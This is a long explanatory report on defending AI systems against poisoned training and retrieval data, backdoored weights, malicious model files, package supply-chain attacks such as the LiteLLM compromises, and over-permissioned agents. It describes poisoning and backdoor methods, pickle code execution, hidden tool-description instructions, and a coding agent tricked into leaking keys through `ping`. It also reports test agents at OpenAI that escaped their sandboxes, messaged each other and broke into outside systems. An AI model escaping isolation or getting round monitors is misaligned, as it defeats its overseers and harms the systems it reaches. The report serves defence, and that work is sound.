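Many systems search a store of documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages, finds those that best match the question and puts a few of them into the context window. False text can take effect as soon as the store's index includes it, because the model's weights don't have to change. The false text then persists across queries, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

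To work, a planted passage has to rank among the top results for the question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. The best-known attack, PoisonedRAG, achieves the high ranking by copying the expected question into the start of the passage, as *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) explains. With five planted passages per question, PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time. The standard tests use stores of about 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages, according to *Divide and Doubt* (2026), so a large store by itself gives little protection.

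A 2026 reproduction cited in the LightRAG paper seems to contradict this, as the attack became less effective when the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. The search method or the choice of documents may explain the difference. In principle, the attack's effectiveness depends on how many good passages compete for the same question, and the total size of the store is only a rough guide to that.

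Some attacks need only one document. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an earlier method whose planted text labels the correct answer as outdated and presents the attacker's answer as current. Its own attack adds a reason for the change and several supposedly independent authorities. The equivalent in the invoice company's store of payment rules would be a memo saying that a supplier no longer needs purchase orders. Planted text can also contain direct instructions to the model. This is called prompt injection and needs other defences.

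Filters can reject passages that are strangely worded or suspiciously alike. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that such filters are limited because the attacker controls the wording and can make a false passage fluent and relevant. Retrieving more passages or comparing them with one another makes it harder for one false document to determine the answer, though an attacker who can plant several may still succeed. Restricting who can add documents doesn't depend on wording. For example, the company could let only two named managers publish payment rules and have the agent search only those rules when it needs one.

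The supplier register is more exposed in one respect. The agent looks up a bank account by supplier number, so an attacker only has to change one row and doesn't have to outrank competing passages.

### What the NSA's guidance catches and misses

The agencies' *AI Data Security*, released in May 2025, lists ten steps for protecting data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of it suits any organisation. Several steps, including encryption and secure deletion, mainly keep data confidential. The table covers the measures in the guidance that most directly address corrupted data.

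| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, which log where each item came from and what happened to it | Items of unknown origin; everything else from a source that turns out to be bad | False data from a source that everyone trusted |
| Hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier | Any change after someone computed the hash | Anything already wrong at that time |
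| Digital signatures on each version | Changes by people without a signing key | Errors or fraud by someone who has a key, or who stole one |
| Append-only storage, checked before each training run | Quiet edits to old records | Bad records that arrived through the normal process |
| Access controls | Writing by people with no need to write | Misuse by people who have that need |
| Filters for unusual records | Crude or careless poison | Poison that resembles ordinary records |
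| Certification by the data or model supplier | Data that the supplier already knows is compromised | Everything the supplier hasn't discovered |
| Monitoring for drift | Changes in inputs or accuracy over time | A backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared |

Hashes work well against split-view poisoning. If the curator publishes a hash of each item, a developer can discard any download that no longer matches. Hashes are much less useful for text crawled from the open web, because there is no checked original to compare with and legitimate pages change often. The NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data avoid using it until there are better ways to establish trust.

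A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can verify. It shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the contents are true. If a dishonest clerk approves 50 invoices from a shell company and the head of accounts signs the exported file, the signature and the hash are both valid. The agencies similarly say that content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's history, give context about authenticity but can't settle whether the content is true. Signatures are still useful because they narrow the list of people who could have falsified the data.

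Drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives, so that the examples it learned from no longer match that data. For example, a supplier might start billing in euros. The agencies suggest that slow changes in performance probably indicate drift, while sudden and dramatic ones are more likely to come from an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but an attacker can cause slow changes by adding a few records a month, and a legitimate change of invoice format can cause a sudden one. A backdoor may not affect performance until someone uses it.

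Newer research undercuts one of the agencies' recommendations. They advise adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them, provided the poisoned examples are few. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that mixing more clean data in with the poisoned examples made little difference to their backdoors. Training on clean data after the poisoned examples did weaken the backdoors, but a company can't put the poisoned records first if it doesn't know which they are.

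### How many records to check

Since valid records can contain false information, someone has to read at least some of them. Suppose 250 of the 50,000 fine-tuning records, or 0.5%, are poisoned. A random sample of 500 has about an 8% chance (0.995^500) of containing no poisoned records, so reading that many looks like a fairly good check.

But this calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every poisoned record they see. A fake invoice that fooled the accounts staff may well fool a reviewer too. If the reviewer recognises only one in five, the chance of catching a poisoned record on each draw falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the chance of catching none rises to about 61%.

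| Poisoned records among 50,000 | Share the reviewer recognises | Chance that a check of 500 finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | All | 8% |
| 250 | One in five | 61% |
| 60 | All | 55% |
| 60 | One in five | 89% |

The rows with 60 poisoned records are included because 60 is within the range that sufficed to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250 poisoned records, a perfect reviewer must read about 600 records to reduce the chance of finding none of the poison to 5%, and a reviewer who recognises one in five poisoned records must read about 3,000. If the poison looks so ordinary that the reviewer never recognises it, reading more records won't help.

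Finding one bad record is also much easier than removing them all. A reviewer who catches one in five would almost certainly find something by reading the whole file, but on average would catch 50 of the 250 and leave 200. That is more than the 50 to 90 that were enough in the fine-tuning experiments. A reviewer who finds a poisoned record should therefore investigate its source as well as delete it.

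Random sampling is unlikely to find poisoned documents in web data. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a random sample of a million will contain an average of 0.25 poisoned documents and has about a 78% chance of containing none. Even if the sample does contain one, the reviewer may read it and accept it.

A check aimed at a particular fraud can do much better. If the 50,000 records involve 800 suppliers, the company can confirm with 800 checks that each supplier exists and delivered something. That should expose a shell company, however ordinary its invoices look, but it would not expose a trigger phrase that someone had slipped into the records of genuine suppliers. The company could look for that separately by searching for unusual phrases that appear mostly in approved invoices.

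### How poisoning shows itself and what recovery costs

Poisoning that damages a model's overall performance is the easier kind to notice, because an ordinary test on clean text can detect the damage if it is large enough. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured Δ, the relative increase in the model's perplexity on clean text. Δ grew with the corrupted share, roughly as Cε^a, where C and a were fitted to the data. The exponent a changed with the model's size and the length of training, so there is no single rule for converting a share of bad data into lost quality.

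Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they don't contain its trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks before post-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) similarly reports that, for models trained to reason step by step, poisoning 2% of the data made the attack succeed over 80% of the time while benchmark scores stayed stable.

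A model with a backdoor can even score higher on tests than one without, so a company choosing by test scores could pick the backdoored model. Souly and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned with poisoned data and one without. On a set of easy science questions, the poisoned version scored 75% and the unpoisoned one 50%. They suspected that the poisoned version had benefited from more varied training examples.

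The first visible sign may therefore be the harm itself. For the invoice agent, that could be a supplier whose invoices the agent never questions, or a run of payments with no matching deliveries. The company can also check the finished model for backdoors, but this needs techniques other than ordinary accuracy tests.

Recovery is easiest for a document store, because the operator can delete the false passage and rebuild the search index without repairing the model. The operator must still find the decisions that relied on the passage, which is only possible if the system logged what it retrieved each time. Without those logs, the invoice company would have to recheck every payment since the passage arrived.

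Deleting a record from a fine-tuning set doesn't remove its effect on the weights. The dependable remedy is to fine-tune the original model the company bought again, using a clean file. Cleaning the file may take much more work than the training. At two minutes a record, one person would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to review all 50,000. Provenance records could cut that to days if they show that the bad examples all came through one clerk or one contractor. The company also needs a copy of the original model and a payment process that can run without the agent in the meantime.

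Further training on clean examples may be cheaper, but it is less certain to remove a backdoor. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, 50 to 100 corrective examples substantially weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't remove it completely, even though the researchers had written those examples to counter a behaviour they already knew about. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived several stages of clean training that didn't target it.

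If the vendor trained its model on poisoned web data, only the vendor can repair the model. The company can switch to another vendor's model, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing, and the second vendor may have trained on many of the same web pages.

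## Protecting the model and the components shipped with it

A model trained on clean data can still be stolen or tampered with, and the other software a customer installs to run it can contain malware. Each problem needs its own protection, because encrypting the weights won't reveal malware in a software package, and a check on the weights file covers only that file.

### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals the weights of a leading model avoids the cost of training one and gets a copy the developer can't take back. The thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and search in private for inputs that fool it.

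A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, by sending it many questions through the ordinary customer interface and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. The imitation is only approximate, and the rival needs its own model and computing power. Because distillation takes so many questions, developers can look for it in their customer traffic. A thief who copies the weights gets the exact model, and the theft may not appear in customer traffic.

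In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable cyber powers |

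RAND's researchers expected protection against the most capable attackers to take years of further investment. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That aim is closest to RAND's third security level, although Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it meant to stop. The company was describing its own security, and it didn't claim it could stop a determined government.

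One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights, which works because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 55 hours to copy it, which gives the developer time to notice.

The hypothetical invoice company has less to lose, since few rivals would want a model trained on its invoices. But the model may reproduce parts of those invoices, including prices and bank details, so the company should encrypt the fine-tuned weights, limit who can export them and log every copy.

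### How a model file can run code

Loading a model may sound as harmless as opening a spreadsheet of numbers, but some model files can run programs. Python, the language that most AI developers use, has a long-established way of saving data called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can call other software. An attack works as follows:

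1. The attacker takes a working model file and adds an instruction that runs a command on the computer.
2. A developer downloads the file and loads it in the usual way.
3. Python follows the instructions in order and runs the attacker's command, before anyone has asked the model a question.
4. The command has the same permissions as the program that loaded the file, so it may be able to read passwords or install more software.
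5. Python finishes rebuilding the weights, and the model works normally.

Tests of the model's answers won't reveal this attack, because the weights may be unchanged.

Safer formats store only data. The best known, safetensors, has a header listing the name, type and shape of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. It has no instruction for calling a function. Since early 2025, PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, has also restricted by default what pickle files can do.

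A data-only format such as safetensors doesn't make the whole download safe. Some models come with separate Python files that the customer must run to use them, and an attacker could still exploit a bug in the loading software. The format also doesn't affect how the model behaves. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, so safetensors stores it like any other weights.

### What hashes and signatures establish

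An attacker who can't put code into the file might still swap it for another model. Hashes and digital signatures help to detect this:

1. The vendor computes a hash of every file in the release, including the settings and any bundled code, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The vendor signs the list with a secret key.
3. The customer downloads the files and computes the hashes again.
4. The customer compares them with the list and uses the vendor's public key to check the signature.

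If a single number in the weights has changed, the file's hash won't match. The customer also needs a trustworthy copy of the public key, because an attacker who controls the download page could replace the files, the list and the key together. For the same reason, a hash published only beside the download gives little protection against such an attacker. The customer should repeat the check whenever it loads the model, since someone could replace the file after installation.

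As with signed data, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are safe. A vendor that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the backdoored model. A dishonest employee could plant a backdoor before release, and an attacker who controlled the vendor's release system could use it to sign a malicious file.

### Looking for backdoors in a signed model

Ordinary tests can miss such a backdoor, even in a model that uses tools. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), models backdoored to leak private data scored less than 1% lower than the originals on a general benchmark.

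*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and compares those changes with the changes in models known to be clean. The method raises an alarm if the model scores higher than every model in a set of clean models.

The original version of the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's changes to a common size before comparing them removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects.

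That is a promising result, but six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 39%, six clean models would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time (0.61^6). The researchers also tried the method on three families of models, and for one the alarm threshold depended on a single clean model. Clean and backdoored models were harder to tell apart in the two families the researchers hadn't used to develop the method.

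The invoice company could try this on its fine-tuned model, since it has the original for comparison. It would also need several clean fine-tuned models, which it would have to train on records it has already checked. The method probably wouldn't find a backdoor already in the original model, because it detects changes made by fine-tuning.

Defenders can also watch for triggers while the model is in use. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested a detector on models that handle both images and text. In an image-retrieval task, the detector caught 92.4% of 1,500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. In a second task, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones.

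At those rates, the invoice agent's 2,000 invoices a month would produce between 52 and 199 false alarms. Staff could review that many, but if only one invoice a month contained a trigger, nearly every alarm would be false. The detector helps by pointing to the suspicious part of the input. In the second task, removing the word it ranked most suspicious cleared the alarm in 491 of 500 cases.

A detector's success also depends on the kind of trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several detectors on language models. All of them did well on a simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly. On a trigger that depended on the context of the request, two established detectors did little better than chance, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. An attacker trying to defraud the invoice company would have good reason to use a contextual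 trigger, such as a particular supplier billing for a particular service.

The company can also test for the fraud it fears most. Suppose a backdoor makes the model approve anything from one shell company, which sent 50 of the 50,000 past invoices. A random sample of 1,000 past invoices has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of including none from that company. The developers could instead write one false invoice in the name of each of the 800 suppliers, with no matching purchase order, and run them through the model with the payment tool disconnected. A sound model should reject all 800. This test would probably expose a backdoor that responds to a supplier's name alone, but it would miss one that also needs a particular phrase.

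### Tools and packages

Developers usually build an agent's scaffolding and connectors from packages, ready-made code downloaded from public registries. Those packages often depend on other packages, so installing one connector can bring in dozens of components that nobody at the company chose.

An attacker can exploit this by publishing a malicious package under a name that closely resembles a popular one and waiting for someone to mistype or misread the name. Checking every new package is hard because the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). An attacker can also take over a genuine package, in which case getting the name right doesn't protect the user.

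Agents add another risk because the model reads a description of each tool before choosing one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If two tools can look up a supplier, for example, the agent may prefer the one described as "official and most accurate", even if the other is better. A description can also contain hidden instructions, and Chu describes how a malicious server could use these to make an agent leak data. Chu's example server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

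A tool can also change after someone approves it. If it runs on a supplier's server, the supplier can alter its description or behaviour without the customer installing anything. A tool on the customer's computer can change too if it downloads the latest version of its components each time it starts.

### The attacks on LiteLLM

Two attacks in 2026 show how this happens. Both involved LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. It is an attractive target because it often holds the customer's access keys for all those providers. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

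The March attack on LiteLLM seems to have begun with Trivy, a scanner its developers used to look for weaknesses in their code. Their system downloaded Trivy without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that a compromised version apparently ran in the environment that held the project's publishing credentials. The attackers obtained the credentials and, on 24 March, uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

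The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and the keys used to log in to other computers. In the second version, it ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) points out that the project's public source code did not contain the malware, so anyone who inspected only the source would have missed the attack.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. A developer at the software company FutureSearch (2026) was using a code editor that automatically started an MCP tool. The tool needed LiteLLM but didn't specify a version, so it fetched the malicious one six minutes after its release. The malware kept starting copies of itself until about 11,000 processes had frozen the developer's laptop. The developer restarted it and at first suspected that an AI coding agent was stuck in a loop. FutureSearch identified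 the malware 48 minutes after its upload.

PyPI received 13 reports from users and blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. This figure counts downloads rather than victims, and one company's systems may download a package many times a day. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the registry and breaks down the time, and because LiteLLM itself told anyone who had installed the package during a period of more than five hours to check their systems.

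The harm went well beyond the download window. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March by signing its releases and no longer relying on long-lived publishing credentials. It also allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports. Yet on 21 October, LiteLLM says, the project's system "built, signed and published" another malicious version.

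*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this attack to a master key that someone had put in a public code repository in May. The team noticed the mistake but never revoked the key, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). On 10 October, an attacker used the key to obtain the access token of the organisation's owner, and then obtained two engineers' tokens. Early in the week of 21 October, the project relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could request and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to request the malicious release and another to approve it.

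The release system took its code from a repository called "Berri-AI" instead of the genuine "BerriAI", which has no hyphen. The resulting version was on PyPI for less than two hours but was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the theft, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, so attackers have no long-lived signing key to steal. But an attacker who controls an authorised release system could still use it to sign malware.

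Customers can avoid many such attacks by waiting to update. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a rule against installing anything released in the past few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked all three malicious versions, since the registry removed each within hours. But a cooldown depends on someone else installing the package and noticing the problem, and it can delay urgent security fixes. PyPI therefore suggests also scanning for known weaknesses, so that those fixes can bypass the wait.

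It also recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of each package, so that a later installation can't silently bring in something new. An estimated 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March took the latest version. A version label alone may not be enough, because it can be reassigned to a different version. In October, the label "main-stable" on LiteLLM's ready-to-run images pointed to the malicious version for more than two hours.

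### An acceptance check for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice company wants to install a new payment connector and a new version of the model it bought. The head of development could require the following checks before either one is used on real invoices.

| Step | What the company does | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the source | Takes exact names and download locations from the vendor's contract, not from a search result | That nobody has compromised the vendor |
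| Wait | Leaves non-urgent releases for three days | That someone would have noticed malware by then |
| Verify the files | Checks every hash and signature, using a public key obtained separately | That the signed files are harmless |
| Check the format | Accepts weights only in a data-only format, and reviews any bundled code | That the weights contain no backdoor |
| Compare with the source | Rebuilds the connector from its public code and compares the result with the package | That the public code is safe; some packages also can't be rebuilt exactly |
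| List and lock components | Records every package, including indirect ones, with its version and hash | That the locked versions were clean to begin with |
| Run in isolation | Starts the software on a separate machine with dummy credentials, and watches what it tries to contact | That it will behave the same way later or with real credentials |
| Test the model | Runs genuine past invoices and the 800 false ones, and scans the fine-tuned weights | That no untested trigger exists |
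| Approve tool descriptions | Reads each description, saves a copy and blocks the tool if the text changes | That the tool does what its description says |

The order of the checks matters because some of them involve running the software. The developers should verify the files and their format before loading the model, even on the isolated machine. If they installed the connector on an ordinary laptop just to inspect it, malware like LiteLLM's could steal their passwords before the inspection began.

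The company should also repeat the checks after every update, since a new model version may have different weights and a new connector may bring in different packages. Chu has published a template for listing the components in a form that software can check automatically. Developers can compare the new list with the old one to see which components changed, so they don't have to review all of them again.

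If the payment connector runs on a supplier's server, the company can't inspect or lock its code. The company can check the supplier's identity and the tool's description, but the supplier could change how the tool handles payments an hour later. The contract should require notice of changes, though an attacker who took over the server wouldn't give any. For a tool that moves money, the company therefore has good reason to choose a connector it can install and lock itself, or to rely on limits outside the connector that still hold if it becomes malicious.

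## Limiting what the agent can do

A payment limit outside the connector still works if the connector or the model becomes malicious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules in other software.

"Untrusted" here means that the system has to stay secure however the model behaves, not that the model is hostile. If the invoice agent requests a $50,000 payment, the payment should fail whether the cause was an instruction hidden in an invoice, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. Operating systems already treat programs this way. Android, for example, keeps an app out of other apps' files without first determining whether it is malicious.

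The researchers favour separate checks mainly because attackers repeatedly got past defences built into image-recognition models, and have kept getting past those built into language models without much extra effort. A separate check is also easier to reason about, because someone can read the rule and see why it blocked a payment. Removing a permission can't make a previously forbidden action possible, provided the checking software works and the rules keep their meaning. Further training of a model doesn't guarantee this.

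As evidence, the researchers examined eleven real attacks on agents. Their summary table links six of them to excessive permissions, and their text adds a seventh. In all eleven, information also flowed somewhere it shouldn't have, which limiting permissions alone may not prevent. Their analysis is good evidence that agent developers are repeating old mistakes. But the researchers didn't rebuild the systems with the old remedies and test them, so it doesn't show how many attacks those remedies would stop.

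### Checking every action

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every requested action against the security policy before it happens. The policy states explicitly which actions and flows of information the operator allows. Complete mediation is the requirement that no request may bypass the monitor. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), along with least privilege, the rule that the policy should give a component only the permissions its task needs.

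Suppose the invoice agent requests payment of invoice 4417 for $400. A reference monitor could handle the request like this:

1. It confirms which agent sent the request and that the agent has a current permission for invoice 4417.
2. It looks up the purchase order and delivery record and checks that they match the invoice.
3. It checks that the company hasn't already paid the invoice.
4. It checks the amount against the $1,000 cap and the day's total against a daily cap.
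5. It takes the supplier's bank account from the register and ignores any account number in the model's output.
6. It attaches the payment credential, sends the payment and records the result.

If a check fails, the monitor sends the invoice to a clerk. Ordinary software can do all six steps because none of them involves interpreting language. The fifth step prevents a common fraud, because an invoice that lists a new bank account can't change where the money goes. But the monitor relies on the company's records, so a false account already in the register would still pass the check.

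The monitor, the policy and the operating system beneath them are part of the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. This base should be small, because every extra feature is another place for a bug. It also has to withstand the model, which may send malformed or misleading requests. Using a second language model as the monitor is therefore risky. It might recognise suspicious requests that fixed rules would miss, but an attacker could fool it too, and nobody can prove that it will apply the policy consistently. It is safer to use the second model as an additional check that can block a payment but can't approve one that the fixed rules reject.

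A single exception can defeat an approval requirement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. In one of the eleven attacks, instructions hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and run `ping` on a web address that contained them. To find that address, the computer had to send a lookup request, which carried the keys to the attacker's server. Anyone reviewing a list of permitted commands therefore also has to consider what each command can do with inputs that an attacker chooses.

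### An identity and permissions of its own

A monitor can't apply the right policy unless it can identify the agent making a request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people commonly share their own work logins with agents. An agent that uses the finance director's login can do whatever the director can, and the logs won't show which of them acted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys. They also recommend keeping a register of approved agents, refusing any agent or key that isn't in it, and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running.

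That comparison matters because agents are easy to create and forget. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, warns of identities that outlast retired agents and of unused credentials that attackers can exploit, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. It also describes "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while its permissions stay the same. For example, if the company gives the invoice agent a newer model that can write and run its own programs, it should review the permissions it chose for the less capable model.

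How long a permission lasts matters as much as what it covers. Many services issue API keys, fixed strings of characters that give access to anyone who has them. These keys are convenient for trying out an agent, but people leave them in settings files and logs where others can find them. The key that led to LiteLLM's October attack still worked about five months after someone exposed it.

A short-lived token is safer. When an invoice arrives, the company's software could issue the agent a token that allows one payment for that invoice and expires after ten minutes. Someone who stole it could at most trigger the $400 payment that the company was about to make to a registered supplier anyway. Some systems also tie a token to a cryptographic key held by the software that requested it, so a copy of the token is useless without that key.

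In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, points out that some systems lose the benefit of short-lived tokens by storing a refresh token, which can obtain new ones, beside the current token. Anyone who steals both has long-lasting access.

The agent doesn't need to hold the payment credential. In the invoice example, the monitor attaches it after the checks, so the model never receives it and can't reveal it. Thakker warns that this fails if the software attaches the credential to any request the agent makes, because a hijacked agent can then use the credential without seeing it. If several agents share one credential behind the monitor, nobody can tell from the payment service's logs which agent made a request.

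### Closing other routes

The monitor can check only the requests that reach it. If the invoice agent can run commands on an ordinary office server, it might find a copied payment credential in a settings file and use it to contact the bank directly. The company therefore has to isolate the agent so that it can reach anything valuable only through the monitor.

One common method is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can reach only selected files and network addresses. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October include sending network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only approved destinations. They also include single-use infrastructure, in which the organisation discards the agent's environment after a task and builds a new one. The agencies advise organisations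 to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes.

The invoice agent needs a connection to its model and to the monitor. It doesn't need web access, a general email account or the ability to install packages. The company could rebuild the agent's environment after each day's invoices, which would remove any malicious program left there, but the agent's saved notes would survive. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its logs, because a hijacked agent could erase the evidence.

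An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how agents can escape isolation by an indirect route. OpenAI was testing agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access and some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents could still use a shared service for downloading software packages. They found that it could make other internet requests for them, and they used it to exchange messages between sandboxes. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

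*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure of complete mediation, because OpenAI had restricted direct connections but not what the package service would do for an agent. An operator can look for the same weakness by checking what else each permitted service can contact and who else can write to it. For the invoice agent, these services include the purchase-order database. If the database can send automatic emails when someone edits a record, an agent with permission to edit records can also send email through it.

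### When the agent acts for someone else

The package service used its own network access to carry out requests from agents that had none. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the general problem using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to save debugging information. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

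A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a junior clerk who is allowed to view invoices but not release payments asks the invoice agent to pay an invoice that a manager has put on hold. A monitor that checks only the agent's rights will let the request through, because the agent is allowed to make payments.

The remedy is to check the rights of both the agent and the person it works for. Thakker suggests first deciding whether an agent is doing a job for the business or a task for one person. An agent that processes the whole company's invoices works for the business and acts under its own identity. An agent that carries out one person's request also has its own identity, but each request includes that person's identity too, and the agent may do only what both are allowed to do. When an agent that can read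 invoices and make payments works for a clerk who can read invoices and edit notes, it can only read invoices. The logs record both identities.

The May 2026 joint guidance describes a procurement scenario that is harder to prevent, in which an attacker uses a compromised minor tool to exploit an agent's broad access. The agencies call this a confused deputy because the attacker uses carefully written requests to get the agent to act. Other agents also trusted the procurement agent's output, so the harm could spread beyond the systems it controlled.

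Checking both sets of rights would stop the attacker if the monitor could trace the request to the minor tool. But the tool's output enters the context window along with everything else, so when the model then requests a payment, it may look to the monitor like a normal request from the procurement agent. Information-flow control is meant to track which material influenced a request.

The agencies also suggest a simpler precaution, dividing the work between agents so that, for example, one reads, one coordinates and one acts. In the procurement scenario, the agent connected to the minor tool could read contracts but not change them or pay anyone. It would pass a short form with fixed fields to a second agent, and the monitor would compare the second agent's requests with the company's records. The attacker could still put false values in the form, but could no longer use the first agent's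 access to approve payments directly.

Permissions should also shrink when one agent delegates to another. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to check a delivery, the second agent needs permission to read one delivery record but not to make payments. The agencies advise against letting agents change their own privileges. They also say an agent may delegate without approval only if the permission has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants.

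### NIST's ten tenets

NIST's Harold Booth and three co-authors brought many of these ideas together in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on 27 October 2026. Their ten tenets draw on more than 600 responses to a NIST concept paper. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what they ask for:

- Each agent has an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
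- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved as the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- The agent's actions go into a record that it can't alter and that reveals tampering.

Separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try is close to treating the model as untrusted. NIST also says no single tenet prevents the confused deputy. An organisation has to combine delegation, least privilege, a separate policy, and access decisions that always give the same result for the same facts.

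NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. According to its August post, organisations can already use SPIFFE, a standard for giving software verifiable identities, and OAuth 2.0, which lets one service give another limited access without sharing a password. Standards for passing permissions along a chain of people and agents, and reducing them at each step, are still under development.

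Consumer agents are a bigger problem. If a customer gives an agent their password, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST says work on binding an agent's credentials to its user's identity is at an early stage. Co-author Ryan Galluzzo said standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

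The invoice company can avoid many of these gaps because it controls the agent, the monitor and the payment tool. It can use existing standards to create identities and issue short-lived tokens. Avoiding the gaps would be harder if a supplier's agent began negotiating with the company's agent, because the company would need a reliable way to learn whom the other agent represented and what it was allowed to agree to.

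### Where the rules come from

People can write an agent's rules by hand, software can generate them for each task, or the system can grant or deny access based on estimated risk. A company can combine these methods, but they fail in different ways.

Hand-written rules suit the invoice agent because it does the same job every day with the same tools. Their main drawback is that they also block harmless exceptions. Suppose 3% of genuine invoices differ slightly from the purchase order, perhaps because a delivery charge changed. A rule that requires an exact match would send 60 invoices a month to a clerk. Allowing a 5% difference might let most of them through, but suppliers could then learn to add 5% to every bill. If they all did, the company would overpay by $40,000 a month.

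Rules generated for each task can be narrower. A general rule might let the agent pay any valid invoice, while a rule for one task might allow it to read invoice 4417 and its purchase order and make one payment of up to $400. This approach also suits general-purpose assistants, whose developers can't know in advance what people will ask for. Usually, a language model translates the request into formal rules, which ordinary software then enforces.

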